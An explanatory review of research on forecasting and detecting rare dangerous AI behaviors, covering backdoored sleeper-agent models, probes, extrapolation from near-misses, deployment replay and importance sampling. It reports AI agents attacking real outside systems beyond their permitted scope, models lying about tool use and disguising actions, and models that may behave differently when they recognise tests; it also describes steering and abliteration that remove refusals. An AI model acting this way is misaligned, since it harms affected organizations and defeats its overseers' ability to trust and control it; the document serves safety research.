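# Do rare dangerous behaviors of AI models have observable precursors?

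## What counts as a precursor of a rare behavior

A rare behavior of an AI model is an output or action that occurs in so few runs that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it. A run is one use of the model from start to finish, whether it gives a single answer or works on a task for many hours. The share of all runs in which the behavior occurs is its base rate. A precursor is anything observable beforehand that is followed by the behavior more often than the base rate, whether or not it causes the behavior. Suppose a model reveals a password in one run in a million, but in one run in a hundred when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The phrase is a precursor, even though the model doesn't reveal the password in 99 of every 100 runs that contain it.

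Researchers are interested in precursors because tests are much smaller than deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If users send a million queries a day, a behavior with a base rate of one in a million happens once a day on average, a calculation that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses to motivate its measurements. For the most serious failures, even one case may be too many. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing such a behavior, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs about three million queries.

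### Two ways to be rare

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a random draw picks one, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Two runs on the same query can therefore part at any token and end in different places. The probability that one fixed query produces the behavior, when the model's answer is sampled in this way, is the query's elicitation probability. The base rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the queries that the model receives:

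base rate = sum over all queries x of (share of x among queries) × (elicitation probability of x)

Models that fail in very different ways can have the same average failure rate. For example, a hypothetical model A always fails on one input in a million and never on the others, while a hypothetical model B fails with probability one in a million on every input. Both fail on average once per million queries, so a tester who draws queries at random, sends each one once and counts failures cannot tell them apart. The tester can distinguish them by resending a query that failed. Model A will fail on it every time. Model B will almost certainly answer well, and the tester would need another million attempts, on average, to see it fail on that query again.

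The two models also differ in what could give warning. A detector that flags only the failing input can exist for Model A. No feature of the input can predict which runs of Model B will fail, because every input carries the same risk. The network's internal state before the first output token can't predict this either, since the network computes that state from the input alone. A failing run of Model B differs from a normal one only in its random draws, so a precursor can appear only once those draws have begun to take the text in a different direction. This might happen hundreds of tokens before the harm or only one token before it.

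The two cases can be merged formally. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, suggests in a talk (Hilton, in *Low probability estimation*) treating the sampling randomness as extra random bits attached to the input. Model B then becomes a version of Model A in which certain combinations of query and bits always lead to failure. This is mathematically convenient but gives a monitor little help, because the obvious way to learn what a given set of bits will lead to is to generate the text.

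Real behaviors mix the two. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five openly available, safety-trained models. When they took only the most probable token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. So far this looks like Model B, since the wording of each request stays the same and whether an answer is harmful depends on chance.

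But the wording of a request also matters a great deal. The same researchers had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests, 25 times each, with no attempt to defeat the safety training. For the request "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer at about 1.3 in ten million. For the most harmful of its 25 rewordings, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 0.28, about two million times higher. The jump would be smaller for a typical rewording. An input detector could in principle flag the risky phrasing, but it could not predict which answers to that phrasing would be the harmful 28%.

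Incidents with agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, show a similar mixture. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts after finding that Claude had broken into real outside systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. The search found four incidents across seven runs, or about one run in 70 million. Yet when Anthropic rebuilt elements of the worst incident as a simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the transcripts came from several models and many involved tasks unrelated to security. Still, it suggests that the behavior was rare mostly because the situation was rare, as with Model A.

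Chance also affected the outcome. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points within that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Outcomes also varied between runs in a separate security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope, with effects on real people and organizations, in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI identified problem cases in 10 of 122 runs across all the models involved. Nine in 43 is not rare, but a behavior that is common in the situation that brings it out can still be rare across everything a model does.

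### When a rare failure becomes common

A base rate describes a model on a particular population of inputs. Researchers call a change in that population, such as the change from test queries to real ones, a distribution shift. In the formula above, a shift changes the shares but not the elicitation probabilities. Model B's base rate therefore stays at one in a million whatever people ask it, while Model A's can be anywhere between zero and one, depending on how often it receives its bad input.

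Hilton cares about failures with probabilities below one in a billion mainly because they can become common when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves exactly as its developers want until the input indicates that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Hardly any input will indicate 2032 before that year, so the measured failure rate will be close to zero until nearly every input starts to trigger the failure. A tester can try to trigger it early by changing the dates on news articles, but Hilton doubts that this would work on a capable model, because other details in the articles, such as the name of the president, would not fit the new date.

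The date in this example is a trigger, an input feature that switches a behavior on. A backdoor is a behavior planted in a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Attackers could plant one by tampering with training, and researchers plant them to create a failure whose cause they know. An attacker who knows the trigger can produce the distribution shift at will by putting the trigger into every query.

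Testing can itself create a distribution shift. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, lists evaluation awareness among the limits of behavioral testing. A model may have learned to recognize inputs that resemble a safety test and to behave differently on them. The absence of signs of a test, which is normal in ordinary use, would then trigger the behavior, and more test queries of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues treat distribution shift separately from scale. Their forecasts address scale and assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

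### Reading and changing internal states

Since outputs may reveal nothing until the failure itself, much of the search for precursors concerns activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. At each token position a transformer carries a running vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

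x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

Here x is the residual stream, the attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feedforward block transforms each position separately. Each layer adds to x instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can persist into later ones, where an observer can measure it.

The simplest tool for detecting a precursor in a model's activations is a linear probe, a type of classifier. The user chooses a direction w, computes the dot product of w with the residual stream at some layer and token, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The hard part is choosing w. In 2024, Anthropic described an unusually simple method for doing this in "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. These models answered coding questions normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and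 inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the final token of each text and used the difference between them as w. They then scored new coding prompts along this direction, before the model had begun its answer.

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to make a behavior more or less likely. Angell and colleagues built theirs much like the probe, taking the difference between average activations on unsafe and safe examples and multiplying it by an adjustable strength. Steering can make a rare failure frequent enough to study. It can also add to the evidence from a probe because, as Barez and colleagues note, a probe establishes only that some information is present in the activations, while an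 intervention tests whether that information affects the output.

Suppose a probe is tested on 100 harmful cases and 10,000 harmless ones, and it flags 90 of the harmful cases and 100 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful cases flagged, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, is 1%. Raising the threshold, the score needed to flag a case, lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The sleeper-agent probe just described reached an AUROC of 0.993. None of these measures depends on how common harmful cases are, so a detector with excellent results can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful cases are rare.

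### Where a precursor could lie

Researchers can look for precursors in four places: the input, the internal state before the first output token, the state or reasoning during generation, and the statistics of runs that ended well.

A trigger is the clearest precursor in an input, but a precursor can also be spread across a whole situation. In Anthropic's incidents, it was a security exercise with an unintended live internet connection and a target that the model could not reach by permitted means.

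The input fully determines a model's internal state before the first output token, but that state can be far easier to use than the input itself. Someone screening prompts for the sleeper agent has to know that the year matters, and only for coding questions. Anthropic's two-text probe didn't require knowing either fact, because the network had already combined both along a direction that a crude method could find. A network trained to contain a backdoor may be an especially easy case, and Anthropic's researchers say the signal may be strong because of how they planted the behavior.

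Once generation begins, an observer can follow both the model's activations and any reasoning it writes out before it acts. The written reasoning is easier to read but may be missing when it matters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the UK incident in simulation with several models. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that went ahead with the attack included written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that relied on such passages would therefore have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks. The figures also don't establish that these passages are precursors, which would require a comparison with runs in which no attack followed. Activations do not depend on what the model writes. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a paper on forecasting an agent's unauthorized actions from its internal states,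 describes them as "a signal it does not write".

Runs that ended well can help forecast the expected risk of a whole deployment, though not which run will fail. A query that drew a harmless answer may have an elicitation probability of half a percent, and a tester who samples it a thousand times will probably see the failure. Jones and colleagues use such near-misses to forecast how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Their method depends on queries having a mixture of elicitation probabilities, as they do in real models. Model A has no near-misses, since each of its elicitation probabilities is either zero or one. Model B has only tiny ones, so a thousand samples of a query would almost always show nothing.

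### Existence, discovery and use

For each of these places, there are three separate questions: whether a signal exists, whether anyone can find it before the first failure, and whether it is accurate enough to act on. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next, and published results often cover only the first.

Model A certainly has a signal, because a rule that flags its one bad input is perfect. Investigators can find that rule in the log after a failure, but beforehand they have a million inputs and no indication of which one to try. Anthropic was in a similar position. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, and it had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution. It added such a test only after the incidents, although the 80% figure suggests that the situation was a strong precursor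 all along.

How accurate a signal must be depends on what the operator does after an alarm. An operator who only sends flagged runs to a second automated check can tolerate many more false alarms than one who stops the work and calls a person. If failure has a one-in-a-million chance overall but a one-in-a-thousand chance after a signal, the signal is a very strong precursor by the definition above, yet 999 of every 1,000 alarms will still be false.

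## Forecasting rare failures from near-misses across many queries

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst queries in a large deployment from the near-misses in a small test. They measure each test query's elicitation probability by sampling many answers. When they can read the model's token probabilities, they sometimes compute it without sampling.

### From near-misses to a forecast

The quantity to forecast is Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n meets or exceeds. If Q(1,000) is 0.01%, one query in a thousand has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behavior. The riskiest of n random queries usually has an elicitation probability near Q(n), so a developer who expects a million queries would want to know Q(1,000,000). With 1,000 test queries, the developer can estimate Q(100) from the ten riskiest and Q(1,000), very roughly, from the riskiest one. Estimating Q(n)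 for larger n requires extrapolation.

Raw probabilities are hard to extrapolate, because they can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and cannot exceed one. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score increases with p, from about −2.6 at p = 0.000001 to 0.4 at p = 0.5, and grows without bound as p approaches one.

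The next step is to take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, the second highest as two in 1,000, and so on. The method assumes that, among high scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score s rises:

log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten points gives the slope a, which is negative, and the intercept b. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for s gives the forecast for a deployment of any size:

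s(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−s(n)))

In terms of probabilities, the straight line means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families, whatever distribution the draws come from. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share falls linearly in the upper tail, and Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow it. They support this choice with an analogy to the training of language models, where the logarithm of the average prediction error falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of computing power grows. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization,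 so it may follow the same pattern. The analogy is not proof, and the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% reach an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.0001. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a factor of 2/3 for a tenfold increase in n. Repeating that factor gives the forecast. (The real method fits all ten of the highest scores, not just two points.)

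| Number of queries n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | forecast |

No query in this test had more than about a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, but the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one with a nearly 2% chance.

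Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, and its forecast is Q(n). Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, they use the line to find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold, and the frequency is then 1/n. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

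Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even when every query is fairly safe. If the line in the example describes the whole population of queries, the base rate is about 1.3 failures per million queries, and the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 12%. More than half of that risk comes from queries with an elicitation probability below 1%, so a developer who looked only for queries that reliably break the model would miss most of it.

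### How accurate the forecasts were

In their first experiments, on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the dangerous information, and the researchers discarded any that already contained a keyword from the answer. They then computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each would reply with one particular sentence giving that information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

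The researchers compared the straight-line method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and extrapolates from its mean and spread. The log-normal forecast therefore relies on typical queries, while the straight-line method uses only the riskiest ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

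| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, some around 10⁻³⁰ or lower, and at that level even a large relative error makes no practical difference. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

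The second set of experiments used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights or other important information outside its developer's control. The queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business might use to make a model act as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick the misaligned answer under a given system prompt. Jones and colleagues report an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above one half, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18. A model's choice between two written options may also be weak evidence of what it would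 do as an agent with real tools.

Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts and 24% of the forecasts on single multiple-choice questions. The log-normal method underestimated it in 72% of the misuse forecasts and about 90% of the multiple-choice ones.

This tendency to overestimate is not a safety margin, because the random error is also large and an individual forecast can still be much too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces an upward bias to the fitting procedure. The procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its true rarity varies from sample to sample and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater on average. The forecast therefore rises too fast as the deployment gets larger. With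 ten points, a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the actual one. The bias grows with the length of the extrapolation, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' observation that their overestimates did too.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. As a check, Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword from the dangerous answer. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. When the worst query's failure rate was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% in three cases out of four.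 But this test was smaller, with at most 10,000 deployment queries, and it covered only failures common enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing from a distribution where failures are common and correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues combined these estimates with the same statistical theory. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict how likely the worst query among new requests was to exceed a given level of risk, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. Because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, this tested whether the estimates hold for new queries more than whether they hold at a larger scale.

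Jones and colleagues propose using the same quantities after release. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would show how close a deployed model has come to a failure, and the fitted line would indicate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. The highest probability would be a precursor in a practical sense, since it could rise before anything harmful happened.

### When the tail is not smooth

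Forecasting this way assumes that the riskiest test queries are milder versions of the riskiest deployment queries. A sharp trigger violates that assumption. Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, while all other queries behave as before. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores would not change, and neither would the forecast of 0.065 for the worst of a million queries. But the deployment would contain about ten queries with an elicitation probability of one, and its base rate would be about 11 in a million instead of 1.3.

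Measuring the 1,000 test queries more carefully cannot fix this, because none of them is a near-miss for the trigger. A tester would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of including the phrase once, and would then see the failure directly, without needing a forecast. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants it to produce no near-misses in testing, which is one reason researchers also look for backdoors in a network's internal activations.

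Schwarzer and Niekum describe the problem mathematically and identify two sources of error that depend on the model, besides the noise and bias of the fit. The first is curvature. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly. The second occurs when the test happens to lack a rare, high-risk kind of query that appears in deployment, which always lowers the forecast.

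The best evidence so far on how often this happens with real failures is discouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, the forecast underestimated the probability of such a reply to the worst deployment prompt.

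One forecast, chosen to illustrate a large error, extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050. It was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times larger than the test set. An offensive first word is a minor failure, and none of these models is near the frontier. But the prompts came from real people, which makes them a harder and more relevant test than queries that a single model wrote for the purpose.

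The difference in prompts may explain why Jones and colleagues got better results. All their queries about a given substance came from one model following one instruction, so the riskiest queries were probably variations on the same few approaches. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect how harmfulness varies across a dataset's prompts more than it reflects the model's distribution of outputs. If so, a good fit on one set of prompts is weak evidence that the same model will have a smooth tail on another.

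Better statistics cannot make forecasts of rare failures reliable when a model's behavior on common queries carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the model's behavior on the test set to forecast its failures on the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error.

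One experiment tested this on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts meant to extract it were moderately difficult, and 0.32% were attacks that an optimization algorithm had tailored to the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. It also made the worst leak far less likely.

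The gain in safety depends on a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In an early run without the safeguard, the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. The approach also needs a training set large enough to include the rare kind of query, so it offers little protection against a trigger nobody has thought of.

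### When the queries change

The forecasts require test queries that resemble those in deployment. Developers can get such queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but attackers change their methods in response to a model's defenses, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated such a change in the password experiment by testing only on the mildest family of prompts and deploying on the others. The squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

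Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by two standard measures of overall difference while their one-in-n queries differ in risk by any amount. They add a much riskier kind of query that makes up only two of every n. This hardly affects any average, but a deployment of n queries will probably contain at least one of these queries. A developer therefore cannot validate a forecast of the tail by checking that the test queries resemble recent traffic overall.

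A bound on the tail itself is more useful. Suppose a developer knows that, at every high level of risk, the share of deployment queries above that level will be at most ten times the share in the test population. The developer can then use the forecast for ten times the planned number of queries. In the worked example, the forecast for 10,000 queries would rise from 0.002 to 0.017. No finite bound exists if deployment includes a kind of high-risk query that the test population entirely lacked, as happens with a new attack.

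### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation deals with the choice of queries more directly, by testing a new model on conversations users have already had with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers can check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

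Unlike Jones and colleagues' method, this one counts actual failures and does not extrapolate. Its advantages are a realistic mix of queries and a setting that models rarely recognize as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled as evaluations 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 the researchers registered forecasts for 20 categories of misbehavior in advance. They filed the first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and filed a revised set in April, a day before they looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, although they came after the release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating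 deployment* (2026), the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. A few of the GPT-5.4 results show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
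| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The last column matters because many rates change little from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, but the results did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on larger changes, and was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the releases, it predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes for content that OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted seven of the 13.

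In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment the study's researchers know of in these ChatGPT releases. When they later simulated the GPT-5.1 release, the automated audit found it, so the method could have exposed a failure nobody had been looking for. But the forecast of the same behavior for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model.

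To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real rate had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for ordinary changes in use between similar models, but Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model with substantially new abilities or tools.

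Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time and a database of earlier responses. They simulated sessions based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and a model trying to tell the simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance.

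Outside researchers lack access to private conversations, so the same team repeated the chat experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest increase given that the conversations dated from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that the replayed WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old chats contain few such situations, so the new model has few opportunities to fail in them.

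The main limit of replaying conversations is that a failure must occur before anyone can count it. OpenAI does not expect the method, at its present scale, to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The 20 categories for GPT-5.4 were all more common, with actual rates between about one in 300 and one in 45,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To measure such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

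## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

The oversampling that Williams and colleagues suggest is a form of importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. A tester who simply counts failures needs to see about 100 of them to estimate their probability with a relative standard error of 10%, so measuring a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million answers. Importance sampling and several related methods can produce an estimate from far fewer answers. They either make the failure more common in a controlled way or infer its probability from the model's internal values, so each depends on an assumption about how the failure comes about.

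### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of a single query. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Let q(x) be the probability of the same answer under a second model, the proposal, which answers harmfully much more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

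elicitation probability = sum over x of p(x) × h(x) = sum over x of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The last expression is an average over answers from the proposal. A tester can therefore sample from the proposal, count each harmful answer as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1 and each harmless answer as 0, and average the results.

Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a query, with a combined probability of one in 10,000:

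| Answer | Probability under the original model | Probability under the proposal | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer 1 | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer 2 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| All harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.6 | 0 |

Ten draws from the proposal would contain, on average, two of each harmful answer. The estimate would be (2 × 0.0004 + 2 × 0.0001) / 10 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. Getting the standard error down to 10% takes about 240 draws from this proposal, compared with about a million from the original model.

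The method can fail badly if the proposal produces some failures much less often than the original model does. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, which the original model gives with probability 0.0001 and the proposal gives only once in a million draws. The true total is now 0.0002. A tester who draws 1,000 answers has a 99.9% chance of missing the third one and reporting about 0.0001. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single draw that counts as 100 pushes the estimate up to about 0.1. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but a single test will almost always give about half the true probability.

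Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering the original model. For harmful requests, they steer it away from refusing, using a direction in its activations that other researchers had linked to refusal. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but also text that the original model would be less likely to write. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is a product over all the tokens in an answer, so a 2% difference per token becomes a factor of about 20,000 over 500 tokens. When the ratios vary this much, a few draws dominate the average and the estimate becomes unstable.

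Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the original model. Mixing draws each token from a weighted average of the original and steered models' probabilities, so the proposal can still produce anything the original can. Switching uses the steered model for only the first part of the answer and the original model for the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the original, so they cancel out of the ratio. Switching helps if a harmful opening is enough to make the original model continue harmfully.

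A perfect proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Every draw would then have a weight exactly equal to the elicitation probability, so one draw would be enough. Nobody can build this proposal directly, but Angell and colleagues use it as a target. They generate answers using random combinations of steering strength, mixing share and switching point. They then reweight the harmful answers to represent the original model's failures and choose the combination under which those answers are most probable. They choose it using 10% of their harmful requests and apply it to all of them.

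Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

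However, these checks covered only failures common enough to find by direct sampling, because the researchers left out requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Some of their other estimates are far lower. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at five in a trillion. For the riskiest of 25 innocuous rewordings, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand. A tester could check the second estimate by direct sampling in an afternoon, but checking the first would take trillions of answers. Harmful answers did appear sooner when the researchers directly sampled the rewordings with the highest estimates, so the finding that wording can change the risk by orders of magnitude does not depend on the exact values of the smallest estimates.

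Another language model classifies answers as harmful or harmless, and its errors also matter more as failures become rarer. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, the estimates will average at least about 0.0001, no matter how safe the tested model is.

Which of two models fails on fewer requests can depend on how many times each is sampled. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same failure rate when they took only the most probable token at each step. With a few random samples per request, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but by 1,000 samples the order had reversed. After 10,000, Llama had failed at least once on 74.0% of the requests, compared with 63.9% for Qwen. A developer comparing the two from a few samples could therefore choose the model that fails on more requests when sampled thousands of times.

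Importance sampling can also help researchers search for precursors. The harmful answers, once reweighted, are a sample of how the original model would fail, and they are available before it has failed on its own. Researchers could examine them for shared openings or internal states. However, the sample includes only the kinds of failure that the proposal produces. Steering against refusal produces harmful compliance but may never produce failures unrelated to refusal.

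### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe version of the model, but they fit a trend instead of reweighting answers. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, works on logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. At each token it combines the logits of the two versions:

logits(α) = α × logits(original) + (1 − α) × logits(less safe)

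The model is the less safe version at α = 0, the original at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, as the original. The less safe version was an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the refusal direction.

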